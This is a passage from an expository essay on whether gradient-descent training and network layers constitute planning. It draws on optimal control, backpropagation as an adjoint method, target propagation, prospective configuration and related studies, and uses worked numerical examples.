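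Taken literally, it also has the odd implication that a program going through a set of labelled photographs twice is learning the first time and planning the second, although it does the same kind of calculation both times. Lang's commuter would be planning if he went over old journeys in bed and improved his habits, even if he drove to work the next morning without thinking. But the improved habits might not help him if he came to a closed bridge, where he would still have to make a new plan.

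Van Hasselt and colleagues recognise this difference themselves. They point out that replay can't plan forward from a new situation, because that exact situation is unlikely to be in the memory. Even if it were, the memory would hold only what happened next, not what would have followed from other actions. A model can predict both. In a small four-room maze, a program that used its model to search ahead from its current position did better when it searched more deeply.

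The wide definition of planning covers both improving a policy in advance and choosing an action now because of where it leads. Much of training is planning in this sense, but that doesn't show that gradient descent looks ahead or sets subgoals, because the definition requires neither. A program that tried random policies in a simulator and kept the best one would also qualify.

### Good designs without foresight

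Natural selection is the best-known process that produces well-fitted designs without foresight. A variant spreads because its bearers leave more offspring, and a harmful change gains no advantage from a further change it might make possible ten generations later. The resulting wings may still look planned. Likewise, the quality of a trained network is no evidence that its training involved foresight.

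Gradient descent uses more information about the next step than natural selection does. Natural selection tests variants, while backpropagation calculates which way to change every weight before the program changes any of them. But gradient descent, like natural selection, doesn't take later steps into account.

The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes systems with two levels. A slow outer process, such as reproduction for animals or bankruptcy for firms, shapes and constrains a faster inner learner. The inner learner can have abilities that the outer process lacks. People, for example, can plan even though the natural selection that produced them does not. So even if gradient descent has no foresight, the networks it produces might have some.

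Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* helps explain why training can do without foresight. A selection process can try an option, get feedback on it and try another, and only the final choice matters. A controller, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets one path, and every decision along it matters. Demski classes both natural selection and gradient descent as selection processes. Gradient descent can produce useless networks for millions of steps, as long as the last one is good. A bad step only wastes computing time, and the program can go back to a saved copy of the weights, whereas a chess player can't take back a move.

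A chess program combines control and selection. It has to control a game in which every move counts, so it tries out moves in its model of the game and selects one to play. Gradient descent has much less need to test its steps in a model first, because little is lost if a trial goes badly.

Demski doesn't think the line between selection and control is sharp, though. Gradient descent considers only small changes to the present weights, and every evaluation takes computing time, so finding good weights quickly is itself a control problem. The short-sighted schedules failed at this problem because they used their limited 250 steps badly. Some search algorithms do model how good the untested options are likely to be, and when each test takes a lot of time or computation, it can be worth planning which option to try next. Demski came to suspect that "selection" and "control" are two ways of analysing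 a process rather than two kinds of process. A training run looks like selection when only the finished network matters, and more like control when the computing time used at each step matters too.

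## Can the layers of a network be read as the steps of a plan?

The second claim is that each layer of a running network can be read as one step from the input towards the right output. Stated this loosely, it is no more informative than saying that a sorting program goes through intermediate lists, but optimal control provides an exact version.

In an optimal-control problem, a system changes in stages. At each stage an engineer can set a control, which together with the current state determines the next state. She looks for the sequence of controls that brings the system as close as possible to a desired end state with the smallest total penalty. Li and Hao (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Deep Learning*, formulated deep network training as a problem of this kind.

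| Optimal control | A climbing aircraft | A network |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | A moment of the flight | A layer |
| State | Height, speed and direction | The hidden representation |
| Control | The angle of the elevator at that moment | The weights of that layer |
| Wanted end state | A certain height and speed | The wanted output |
| Cost along the way | Fuel or time | Usually none, or a penalty on large weights |

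Each part has the same single counterpart throughout, so this version passes the first of the three tests for an analogy. The surprising row is the one for controls, which matches a planner's choices to the weights rather than to the hidden representations. The input and the weights determine the hidden representations, so only the weights can be chosen, and only during training.

### Backpropagation as a control method

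Suppose for simplicity that each layer holds one number. Call the number in layer k h(k), so that h(0) is the input and h(N) is the output, and call the weight that acts on it w(k). Every layer then computes

h(k+1) = f(h(k), w(k))

Control engineers call this the state equation. In the simplest networks, f multiplies the two numbers, but it can also include a rule such as replacing negative results with zero. The loss L depends only on the output, but changing an early weight alters every later state, so the effect on the loss isn't obvious.

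The usual remedy is to add the state equations to the loss. Mizutani and Dreyfus (2005), in *Stagewise Newton, differential dynamic programming, and neighboring optimum control for neural-network learning*, multiply each one by a number λ, a Lagrange multiplier, and get

J = L(h(N)) + Σ λ(k+1) × [f(h(k), w(k)) − h(k+1)]

where the sum runs over all the layers. Each bracket is zero as long as the states obey the state equation, so J equals the loss whatever the multipliers are. We can therefore pick the multipliers for which a small change in any one state leaves J as it was. These are

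λ(N) = ∂L/∂h(N)

λ(k) = λ(k+1) × ∂h(k+1)/∂h(k)

Here ∂L/∂h(N) is the rate at which the loss changes with the output, and the other rate has a similar meaning. The second line is the adjoint equation. It starts at the output and runs backward, and each λ(k), or adjoint, is the rate at which the loss changes with the state of layer k. Only a weight's direct effect on the next layer is left to work out:

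∂L/∂w(k) = λ(k+1) × ∂h(k+1)/∂w(k)

A forward run gives the states, a backward run gives the adjoints, and their product gives the gradient. This procedure is backpropagation. In the earlier network with weights of 0.5 and 3, the rates of 4 for the output and 12 for the hidden value were adjoints with the sign reversed.

At the best weights, all these gradients are zero. In principle a program could solve for such weights directly, but the equations are intractable because the states and the adjoints both depend on the weights, as Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues explain in *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026). Programs take gradient steps instead.

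For example, suppose a chain of two weights, both 1, should map an input of 1 to an output of 2, and the loss is half the squared gap. The forward run gives a hidden value of 1 and an output of 1. The adjoint of the output is 1 − 2 = −1, and multiplying it by the second weight gives the adjoint of the hidden value, also −1. The gradient for each weight is the adjoint of the state after it times the state before it, so both gradients are −1. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 raises both weights to 1.1, and the output rises to 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21.

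This is a kind of lookahead. Gradient descent accounts for only one training step at a time, but within that step it adjusts the first layer according to its effect on the last, even if there are a hundred layers in between. It calculates that effect assuming the other weights stay fixed. In the chain, this gives a predicted output of 1.2, and the extra 0.01 comes from changing both weights at once.

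However, the target output doesn't determine the steps that lead to it. Any two weights whose product is 2 will produce it, so the hidden value could be 0.5 or 40. Training that starts with equal weights ends with both at about 1.41 because they started equal.

### From flight paths to networks

Aerospace engineers used this method long before it became standard for training networks. Kelley (1962) described using the gradient method, which he traced back to the mathematician Cauchy, to choose flight paths. He noted that Arthur Bryson and his colleagues had independently developed a similar scheme. One problem Bryson's group solved was how an aircraft should fly to reach a certain altitude in the shortest time.

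Recht (2016), in *Mates of Costate*, traces the adjoint method to Bryson's 1961 paper on multistage allocation processes. He relied on Stuart Dreyfus for this attribution because he couldn't find the proceedings. In 1962, Dreyfus derived the method's formulas from the chain rule alone, as most accounts of backpropagation do now. Dreyfus (1990), in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure*, pointed out that neural-network researchers had rediscovered the formulas under another name.

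By then some of those researchers had seen the connection too. Le Cun's *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Propagation* (1988) derived backpropagation from a Lagrangian, with the network's equations as the constraints. *Depth-Adaptive Neural Networks from the Optimal Control viewpoint* (Aghili and Mula, 2020) also credits Pineda with connecting backpropagation to the adjoint in 1988.

The control formula is slightly more general than ordinary backpropagation because it allows a loss at every stage. Mizutani, Dreyfus and Nishio (2000), in *On derivation of MLP backpropagation from the Kelley-Bryson optimal-control gradient formula*, used this to set target values for hidden units as well as for the output. A person can therefore give a network waypoints, but ordinary training sets targets only for the output.

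### One set of weights for every input

So far the chain has had only one input. Suppose it must also turn an input of 2 into 2. The chain multiplies both inputs by the same number, the product of its weights, but the first input needs a product of 2 and the second needs a product of 1. A product of 1.2 gives the smallest total squared error. The outputs are then 1.2 and 2.4, and more training won't reduce this error.

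If one aircraft starts at 1,000 metres and another at 2,000, an engineer can work out separate controls for each, whereas a network must use the same weights for every training example. Mizutani and Dreyfus therefore describe ordinary optimal control as network learning with a single training example. Dreyfus had shown how to treat many examples in the same framework by joining them into one large network whose state lists the hidden values for all of them. In the chain, that state starts at (1, 2) and should end at (2, 2). But the weights can only multiply both numbers by the same factor, so the nearest point they can reach is (1.2, 2.4).

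Engineers distinguish open-loop control, which is fixed in advance, from feedback control, which depends on the system's current state. A sprinkler on a timer is open-loop, while one with a moisture sensor uses feedback. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe training as the design of an open-loop control, because the same weights must apply to every input. With feedback, even the simple chain could succeed by leaving the input unchanged in the first layer, then doubling a hidden value of 1 and leaving a hidden value of 2 unchanged.

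Dynamic programming produces feedback rules of this sort. It works back from the last stage and finds the best control for every state the system might be in. But the number of states soon becomes unmanageable. If a layer holds ten numbers and each can take ten values, the layer has ten billion possible states. Backpropagation avoids this problem by computing only along the paths that the training examples take, but it produces a fixed set of weights rather than a feedback rule.

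Suppose the father with the flat battery had to write a single list of instructions for all the families in town. "Telephone the shop" would be useless to families whose cars work, but the list could contain conditions, such as "if the car is dead, telephone the shop". A layer can do something similar if it does more than multiply. Suppose the chain has a second hidden value, which is the input minus 1, or zero if that is negative, and the output is twice the first hidden value minus twice the second. An input of 1 gives 2 − 0 = 2, and an input of 2 gives 4 − 2 = 2. The same weights have different effects depending on the state.

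The lack of feedback therefore matters less than it seems to. An aircraft needs feedback partly because the wind may blow it off course, and no similar disturbance occurs between two layers of a network. Some newer designs also come closer to feedback. In selective state-space models, which Rodríguez Abella and colleagues discuss as an alternative to the networks behind most chatbots, the network computes some of its weight matrices from its input. The learned numbers are still fixed, but they now define a rule for setting the controls.

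The exact version also does fairly well on the second test, whether relations carry over. The father phones the shop because of what the call makes possible, and similarly, the first layer has its weights partly because of what later layers do with its result. But that dependence arises in training, when a program has the wanted output and can compute adjoints. A finished network usually has neither when it runs. Its layers are steps of a plan in the same way as the stages of a preprogrammed rocket flight, where the rocket carries out controls that someone or something else worked out.

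### What control theory has added

The likeness does well on the third test, which is whether it helps predict or build anything new. One result concerns networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1, or −1, 0 or +1, a restriction engineers sometimes use to save memory. Gradient descent can't train these networks directly, because their weights can't change by small amounts.

Li and Hao used the maximum principle, a central theorem of optimal control due to Lev Pontryagin and his coworkers. They score each layer by multiplying its next state by its adjoint with the sign reversed, adding this up over all the training examples, and subtracting any penalty on the weights. Under certain conditions, the best weights for the whole network also give each layer its highest possible score. Their method runs the network forward, runs the adjoints backward, and then picks the highest-scoring weights in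 every layer. It repeats these steps without taking derivatives with respect to the weights.

The basic form of this method can fail, as the two-weight chain shows. Suppose each weight must be −1 or +1, and they start at −1 and +1. An input of 1 gives a hidden value of −1 and an output of −1, while the target is 2. Both adjoints are −3. The first layer's score is highest with a weight of +1 and the second's with −1, so both weights flip and the output is still −1. In the next round they flip back, and the cycle repeats forever. Flipping only one weight, whichever it was, would have given an output of 1, the best available.

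The method's weakness is that it chooses each layer's weights as if the others would stay the same. Li and Hao proved a bound on the change in the loss that includes the gain in the scores and a penalty for how much the new weights disturb the states and adjoints. They used it to design steadier versions of the method. They also needed the bound because the maximum principle doesn't hold in general when the weights can take only discrete values. Their trained networks performed competitively, and those that allowed zero as a weight ended up with a great many zeros, so they take less space to store.

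Control theory has also supplied a faster way to compute the steps of Newton's method. These steps are better than those of gradient descent because they use curvature, or how the slope changes, but solving for all the weights at once takes work that grows with the cube of the number of layers. Mizutani and Dreyfus showed that a method Dreyfus devised for control problems in 1966 finds the same step with work that grows in proportion to the number of layers.

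Other results treat depth as continuous. In a residual network, each layer adds a change to the state instead of replacing it:

h(k+1) = h(k) + Δt × f(h(k), w(k))

Benning, Celledoni and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning as Optimal Control Problems*, start from the fact that a residual network, in which each layer adds a change to its input, follows a differential equation in small steps by Euler's method. A navigator does much the same when she estimates a ship's next position by adding its velocity times the time elapsed to its current position. With many layers and small steps, the network's states trace an almost smooth path, so mathematicians can use the theory of continuous control. They have also designed new networks by replacing Euler's method with other methods for solving differential equations.

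This picture doesn't fit every network. Aghili and Mula point out that it requires all the layers to have the same width, and many networks narrow or widen along the way. Learned weights also don't have to change smoothly with depth. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe how penalising weights that change too quickly from one layer to the next can make the layered problem approach the continuous one as depth grows.

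The continuous picture gives a new way to study what networks can compute. A system is controllable if some choice of controls can carry it from any starting state to any end state. The simple chain isn't controllable, because no choice of weights takes (1, 2) to (2, 2). Rodríguez Abella and colleagues report a theorem for residual networks in which the rule that each unit applies satisfies a mild condition. For any finite collection of inputs, some set of weights carries them all as close as desired to their wanted outputs. The hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve whose slope is 1 minus the square of its height, satisfies the condition. The network can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if every layer has at least 2m + 1 numbers, where m is the larger of the number of inputs and the number of outputs, so three per layer are enough for one input and one output.

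Remarkably, one open-loop control can steer infinitely many starting points. But the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent may fail to find them. The theorem also holds for any choice of target outputs, even ones picked at random.

Control theory makes a more specific prediction about very deep networks. The economist Paul Samuelson and his co-authors noticed that the best long-run plan for a growing economy usually moves towards a certain pattern of growth, follows it for most of the time, and leaves it only near the end. They compared this to a long car journey on which it is worth making a detour to reach the turnpike, an American toll motorway. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, find the same pattern in air travel, where the pilot is busy during take-off and landing but the flight hardly changes in between.

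For linear systems with quadratic costs, they prove that the distance from the turnpike at time t is at most a constant times

e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t))

where T is the total time and ν is a positive number that depends on the system. If ν is 1 and T is 20, this expression is about 1 at either end and less than 0.0001 in the middle.

If layers are moments in time, a very deep network covers a long period. Trélat and Zuazua therefore expect little to happen in it except near the input and the output, and they cite earlier work that found this pattern. They conclude that making networks very deep isn't the way to improve results. But their theorem assumes a penalty at every moment, which discourages straying from the turnpike. Their formulation for networks penalizes only the final output, and in the two-weight chain such a loss left the middle value entirely free. Whether the middle layers of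 a trained network do little may therefore depend on details such as penalties on the weights. Researchers can check by measuring how much each layer changes the state.

### Planning through a frozen model

The flight engineers used the same equations for planning in the ordinary sense. They had a fixed model of how an aircraft moves and adjusted the controls until the simulated flight ended well. If a trained network replaces their equations of motion, that network is a learned world model, and a program can plan by running gradient descent on the actions while the weights stay frozen.

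Suppose a model predicts that a trolley's next position will be its current position plus the action. The trolley starts at 1, the goal is 2, and the program plans two actions, both initially 0. The predicted end position is 1, so with half the squared gap as the loss, both adjoints are −1, as in the chain of weights. A step of 0.1 raises each action to 0.1 and the predicted end position to 1.2. After enough steps, both actions are 0.5, and the trolley moves only then. If the trolley starts at 2 instead, the gap is zero and the program leaves both actions at 0. Each starting point gets its own plan, so the program doesn't have to compromise between them.

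Werbos stressed that backpropagation can calculate derivatives for any large system built from known differentiable functions, whether or not it is a neural network. The system could be a model that predicts an aircraft's height or, as in some recent robot planners, a compressed description of the next camera image.

In a 1990 variation, Derrick Nguyen and Bernard Widrow taught a network to back a trailer truck up to a loading dock. They first trained one network to predict how the truck would move. They then froze it and ran backpropagation through a chain of its predictions to adjust a second network, which chose the steering angle from the truck's position. The second network could then steer from new positions without further planning. *A simplification of the backpropagation-through-time algorithm for optimal neurocontrol* describes the result of such training as an approximation to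 the best feedback rule. The training requires some knowledge of how the process responds to small changes, which the first network provided for the truck.

| Procedure | What stays fixed | What changes | Where the goal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a network | The training inputs and wanted outputs | The weights | In the loss, as the wanted outputs |
| Running a trained network | The weights | The hidden representations and the output | Nowhere, unless it is part of the input |
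| Planning through a model | The model's weights, the present state and the goal | The actions | In the loss, as the goal state |
| Training a controller through a model | The model's weights and the goal | The controller's weights | In the loss, as the goal state |

By the standard of the father's problem, the trolley program plans, because it picks its actions for their predicted results. It also has one advantage over training a network by gradient descent, because it can check its predictions against the world. Suppose the real trolley can move only 0.3 at a time. It will end at 1.6 after two actions, although the model predicted 2. If the program measures the position after every action and plans again from there, it will detect the shortfall and keep moving the trolley. This method, which engineers call model predictive control, turns a series of open-loop plans into feedback.

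### Layer depth is not time in the world

One objection to reading layers as steps is that nothing in the world changes while a network runs. When a network labels a photograph of a cat, the numbers in layer five don't describe the cat at a later moment than those in layer four. Benning and colleagues let training adjust the length of the time steps, which would make little sense if the steps measured real time.

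The objection doesn't affect the mathematics. Control theory requires only that stages follow one another, whatever happens at each stage and however long it takes, so backpropagation, the method for discrete weights and the approximation theorems remain valid. But the objection does mean that we can't infer from a network's layers that it makes plans about the world. A network that computes its output in fifty layers hasn't necessarily evaluated fifty future states of anything, or any at all.

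Treating depth as time doesn't introduce a goal either. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe research that does this for transformers, the networks behind most large language models. A transformer represents a text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer mixes information between them. In a simplified version with the same weights at every layer, the tokens' representations converge to the same value from almost any starting point. Under some conditions they first gather in several clusters and stay there for a while. The layers therefore move the representations step by step toward a common end state, though nobody has specified a goal or trained the weights to reach one.

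In some networks, however, depth does correspond to time in the world. The chain of predictions that Nguyen and Widrow used is one large network in which each block of layers stands for one movement of the truck. Another example is a neural ODE, a network in the form of a differential equation, trained on measurements of a swinging pendulum. A point halfway through its depth can represent the pendulum halfway through the recording. The objection does not apply to these networks, because people built the correspondence into them.

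Language models have a second sequence besides their layers, which is the sequence of tokens they produce. A model runs through all its layers to produce one token, adds that token to its input, and runs through them all again. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues compare this to a feedback loop. A token's position is much closer to time in the world than a layer's depth is, because a reader sees the words in order but never sees the layers. If a user interrupts with a correction, the next run starts from a different input, and the same weights can produce a different continuation.

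## Are hidden layers subgoals on the way to the answer?

The third claim is that hidden representations are subgoals, and a small problem called exclusive-or shows why someone might believe it. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network without a hidden layer can't do this, because it only multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the output should be 0, so the threshold can't be negative. When only one input is 1, the output should be 1, so each weight must exceed the threshold. The sum of the weights then exceeds it too, so the network wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

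Two hidden units, each a single number in the hidden layer, solve the problem. One computes OR, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and the other computes AND, which is 1 only if both are.

| First input | Second input | OR | AND | Wanted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is now just OR minus AND. This looks like the father's plan, in which the car had to work before he could drive. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation can find useful hidden representations from only examples of inputs and desired outputs. Exclusive-or was one of their test problems.

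The hidden units don't have to compute OR and AND, however. They could compute "the first input but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and the output could add them. Or one unit could count the inputs that are 1 while the other computes AND, and the output could subtract twice the AND from the count. All three networks give the same four answers, so we can't tell from the task which intermediate values a network uses.

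Some tasks leave a network less freedom to skip intermediate steps. One example starts with a rule that doubles any number up to ½ and replaces any larger number x with 2 − 2x, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.4. Applied ten times, the rule gives a zigzag of 1,024 straight pieces, which a deep network can compute by repeating one small module. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents a theorem by Matus Telgarsky about such zigzags. For any large enough L, there is a zigzag that a network can compute exactly with a depth and a number of units both on the order of L², but every network with at most L layers and 2^L units misses it by at least 1/32 on average. Intermediate steps can therefore save an enormous number of units, though the theorem doesn't prove that training will find the compact solution.

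### A direction is not a target

A planner may also have several subgoals to choose from. The father could take a taxi instead of repairing the car. So the variety of hidden codes doesn't refute the claim about subgoals. The claim depends on whether anything sets an intermediate state as an aim and then works towards it. In the planning program, "the car works" stays on the stack until the program finds that it is true, and the program can look for another way to achieve it if the first one fails.

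Backpropagation gives a hidden value a direction to change in, but no target to reach. In the earlier network with weights of 0.5 and 3, an input of 2 gave a hidden value of 1, and the loss fell at a rate of 12 as that value increased. After the first step raised the value to 1.48, the program would compute a new direction without checking whether 1.48 was too high or too low.

OR and AND are useful intermediate results in the trained network, then, but ordinary training never sets them as targets.

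### Training methods that do set targets

Other training methods do give each hidden layer a target. Roulet and Harchaoui (2021), in *Target Propagation via Regularized Inversion*, trace one of them, target propagation, to work by Le Cun and others in 1988. *Difference Target Propagation* (2014) defines a layer's target as a value near its present one that should lead to a lower loss. A typical version works like this:

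1. Run the network forward and record the values in every layer.
2. Choose a target for the output.
3. Use an inverse of the last layer to estimate which hidden values would have produced that target.
4. Repeat this for each earlier layer.
5. Change each layer's weights to bring its values closer to their target.

In the network with weights of 0.5 and 3, the last layer multiplies by 3, so its inverse divides by 3 and turns an output target of 5 into a hidden target of about 1.67. Raising the first layer's weight to about 0.83 produces that hidden value, and the output is then 5. But if the second layer's weight is also changed to produce 5 from the old hidden value of 1, that weight becomes 5 and the output jumps to about 8.3. This overshoot is one reason to move only part of the way to each target.

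Most layers have no exact inverse. For example, if a layer replaces negative sums with zero, nobody can recover those sums from its output. Many versions therefore train a second set of weights to approximate the inverse. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, identifies the errors of these learned inverses as a main difficulty of the early versions.

Difference target propagation corrects for such errors. Suppose the learned inverse always gives an answer 0.2 too high. It then turns the target of 5 into 1.87 and the actual output of 3 into 1.2. The method adds the difference, 0.67, to the actual hidden value of 1, which gives the right target of 1.67. According to the survey, this correction brings the method's performance closer to that of backpropagation.

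Roulet and Harchaoui calculate the inverses instead of training them, and their experiments showed that the calculation needs some regularization. Without it, if the last weight were 0.01, closing a gap of 2 in the output would mean changing the hidden value by 200.

Another problem is that every photograph of a cat has the same label, so an inverse that uses only the output target would give all of them the same hidden target. The original difference method was meant to replace gradients with targets, but *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) points out that it took the target for the last hidden layer from the gradient of the loss, presumably to avoid this problem.

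Directions and targets differ partly in degree. *GAIT-prop* (2020) shows that if the targets are extremely close to the present values, and the method adjusts them for the slope of each layer, the weight changes become equivalent to those of backpropagation. A target that close is little more than a direction. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a model of brain circuits in which one setting controls how strongly errors push the activity of neurons. With a weak push, the model learns in a way similar to backpropagation, and with a strong one it learns from targets.

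### Settling the activity before changing the weights

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) studies a related method called prospective configuration. The paper illustrates it with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell.

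Suppose the bear's network has one input for the sight of the river, one hidden value and two outputs, and all its weights are 1. The target outputs are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. Only the sound is wrong, but backpropagation lowers both the weight from the hidden value to the sound and the weight from the sight to the hidden value. The smell depends on the same hidden value, so the bear now expects to smell less salmon too.

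Prospective configuration first holds the input and the desired outputs fixed and lets the hidden value move. Song and colleagues compare the network to a machine in which springs connect sliding nodes. The sight and the smell pull the hidden value towards 1, and the silence pulls it towards 0. If all three springs are equally stiff, the hidden value settles at ⅔. At that value the smell would be a third too weak, so the method also raises the weight from the hidden value to the smell. The table uses step sizes of 0.1 for backpropagation and 0.25 for prospective configuration so that the sound falls by the same amount in both.

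| | Sight to hidden | Hidden to sound | Hidden to smell | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backpropagation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Prospective configuration | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Song and colleagues measure this side effect with target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the change in the outputs and the straight line to the target outputs. A value of 1 means that the outputs move straight to the target. In the example, target alignment is about 0.88 for backpropagation and 0.98 for prospective configuration. In their simulations with random networks, backpropagation's alignment dropped as they added layers, while prospective configuration's stayed much higher.

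They then compared the two methods on standard tasks, choosing the best step size for each. Prospective configuration learned faster in a 15-layer network that classified images. It also forgot less when training alternated between two sets of five kinds of clothing, adapted faster when the meanings of some outputs kept changing, and did better on three reinforcement-learning tasks. Much of its advantage came in conditions like those animals learn in, such as changing the weights after every example. Engineers usually average over a batch of examples instead, and backpropagation works much better that way, so these results don't show that engineers should switch to prospective configuration.

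Song and colleagues also tried to reproduce an experiment on people. Participants moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Some later trials paired the "blue" force with a red background, and after one such trial, participants moved differently when the background was blue. A network trained by prospective configuration did the same, because the force activated the hidden unit that stood for the blue context. Backpropagation did not change the weights from that unit, because the blue input was off. The result is suggestive, but neuroscientists still disagree about how the brain learns. De Haan, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2025) describe backpropagation and learning from targets as the two main competing theories of learning in the neocortex.

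A drawback is that the hidden values need time to settle for every example. Song and colleagues cite a variant that changes the weights after every step of settling and is about as fast as backpropagation. The end result may also be similar to backpropagation's. Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks*, proved that networks trained this way converge to points where the gradient of the ordinary loss is zero, which is also where gradient descent would stop.

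During training, the hidden values in these methods come close to being subgoals, because the method works them out from the target output and then changes the weights to produce them. They no longer play this role when someone uses the trained network, because there is no target output to influence them. The networks that Song and colleagues used then give the same predictions as an ordinary network with corresponding weights.

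### When people supply the intermediate answers

People can also choose the intermediate targets. In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2013) designed a task to test how much this helps. Each picture has 64 by 64 black or white pixels and contains three shapes, similar to Tetris pieces, randomly rotated and scaled. The network has to determine whether all three are the same kind of shape. The lower part of the network computes eleven numbers for each of 64 patches, enough to identify one of ten shapes or an empty patch. The upper part uses those numbers to determine whether the shapes match.

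With hints, they first trained the lower part to name the shape in each patch and then trained the upper part on the final question. Without hints, they trained both parts together on the final question alone. The journal version, *Knowledge Matters* (2016), gives these error rates on new pictures, where guessing would be wrong about half the time:

| Training pictures | With hints | Same structure without hints |
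|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

With 20,000 pictures and no hints, the network got every training picture right but did little better than guessing on new ones. A larger network without hints reached an error rate of 6.7 per cent with 80,000 pictures. Most of the other methods tested, including decision trees and support vector machines, stayed near 50 per cent. An ordinary network given the name of the shape in each patch as its input quickly learned the task perfectly. The names make the remaining problem easy, just as having OR and AND makes exclusive-or easy.

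Gülçehre and Bengio suspected that combining two difficult tasks had created a barrier to training, and that people get past such barriers because others teach them useful concepts. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved the task completely without hints. They used better starting weights, a different rule for negative sums, rescaling of the values in each layer and an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, none of which specifies what a hidden layer should compute.

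Some problems, though, can be learned only with intermediate answers. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved this for networks that produce their answers as a sequence. In one example, the network has to say whether the number of 1s among the relevant bits of a string is odd. Only half the bits are relevant, and the network isn't told which half. If four bits are relevant, the training examples give the answer for the first two, then the other two, then all four. Each answer is an exclusive-or of two earlier values.

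During training the network is given the correct intermediate answers, but afterwards it has to produce them itself and build on them. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps, so ten steps that each fail one time in a thousand give at most a 1 per cent chance of error.

A simple network trained on the intermediate answers can reach any error rate above zero, and the number of training steps grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Gradient-based methods can't learn this task efficiently without those answers. Under standard assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory, some problems have easy intermediate steps, but no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than guessing on them unless it is trained on those steps. Wies and colleagues also cite an experiment on adding eight-digit numbers, in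 which training on the intermediate calculations raised accuracy from about 35 per cent to over 99 per cent.

Besides dividing up the work, however, the intermediate answers in the example with the bits also show which bits matter, and finding those is the hard part. In both studies, someone who already knew how to break the problem down supplied the steps. If ordinary training produced good subgoals by itself, this help would matter much less.

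### When the hidden layer hardly changes

A network can reach a low loss while its hidden representations stay almost the same. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training. Suppose a chain of two weights, both 1, receives an input of 1, and we subtract 1 from the result so that the output starts at 0. To reach a target of 2, the product of the weights has to rise from 1 to 3, and the hidden value rises from 1 to about 1.73. If we multiply the output by 100, the product has to rise only to 1.02, and the hidden value ends at about 1.01.

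Chizat, Oyallon and Bach show that essentially any model can train with its parameters barely changing if its output starts close to zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor. Large random starting weights have this effect in a network with one hidden layer. Such a hidden layer can be useful without being adapted to the task. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) concerns an extreme case, in which random layers can separate classes that don't overlap.

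Lazy training is probably not the usual reason deep networks succeed, because Chizat and his colleagues found that image-recognition networks performed worse when trained this way. But its existence means that a falling loss is not evidence that the hidden layers are moving towards subgoals.

### Do the layers approach the answer in order?

If hidden representations were stages on the way to an answer, each layer should come a little closer to it. Researchers can test this with a linear probe, a classifier without hidden layers trained to read the answer from the values of one layer. For exclusive-or, a probe fails on the inputs but succeeds on the layer that holds OR and AND. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio found that deeper layers separated the classes better. They called this "purely an indirect consequence" of the requirement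 that training imposes on the last layer.

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found a more exact pattern. They measured how widely the examples of each class scatter around their average, relative to the distances between the averages of the classes. Suppose two classes have averages of −1 and 1, and every example lies 0.5 from its class average. This measure, which they call separation fuzziness, is then 0.5² / 1² = 0.25. If a later layer brings the examples to within 0.1 of the averages, it drops to 0.01. In trained networks, He and Su found that the fuzziness after layer l is approximately

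D(l) = ρ^l × D(0)

where D(0) is the fuzziness of the raw data and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. In a 20-layer network that classified pictures of clothing, ρ was 0.818. The fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers and fell to roughly 2 per cent of its original value by the last hidden layer. In a network like this, the middle layers do as much as the others, quite unlike the turnpike pattern.

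The pattern emerged only with training. Before training, the fuzziness could rise from layer to layer. During training, the early layers improved faster at first, and the later ones caught up after about 100 passes through the data. The same pattern appeared in several types of image network.

A network's layers can make regular progress toward the answer without a plan. Suppose a network multiplies its input by four weights in turn and is trained to turn 1 into 16. If the weights start equal, gradient descent keeps them equal, so they all end at 2 and the value doubles at each layer, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. Nobody set 2, 4 or 8 as a target for the earlier layers.

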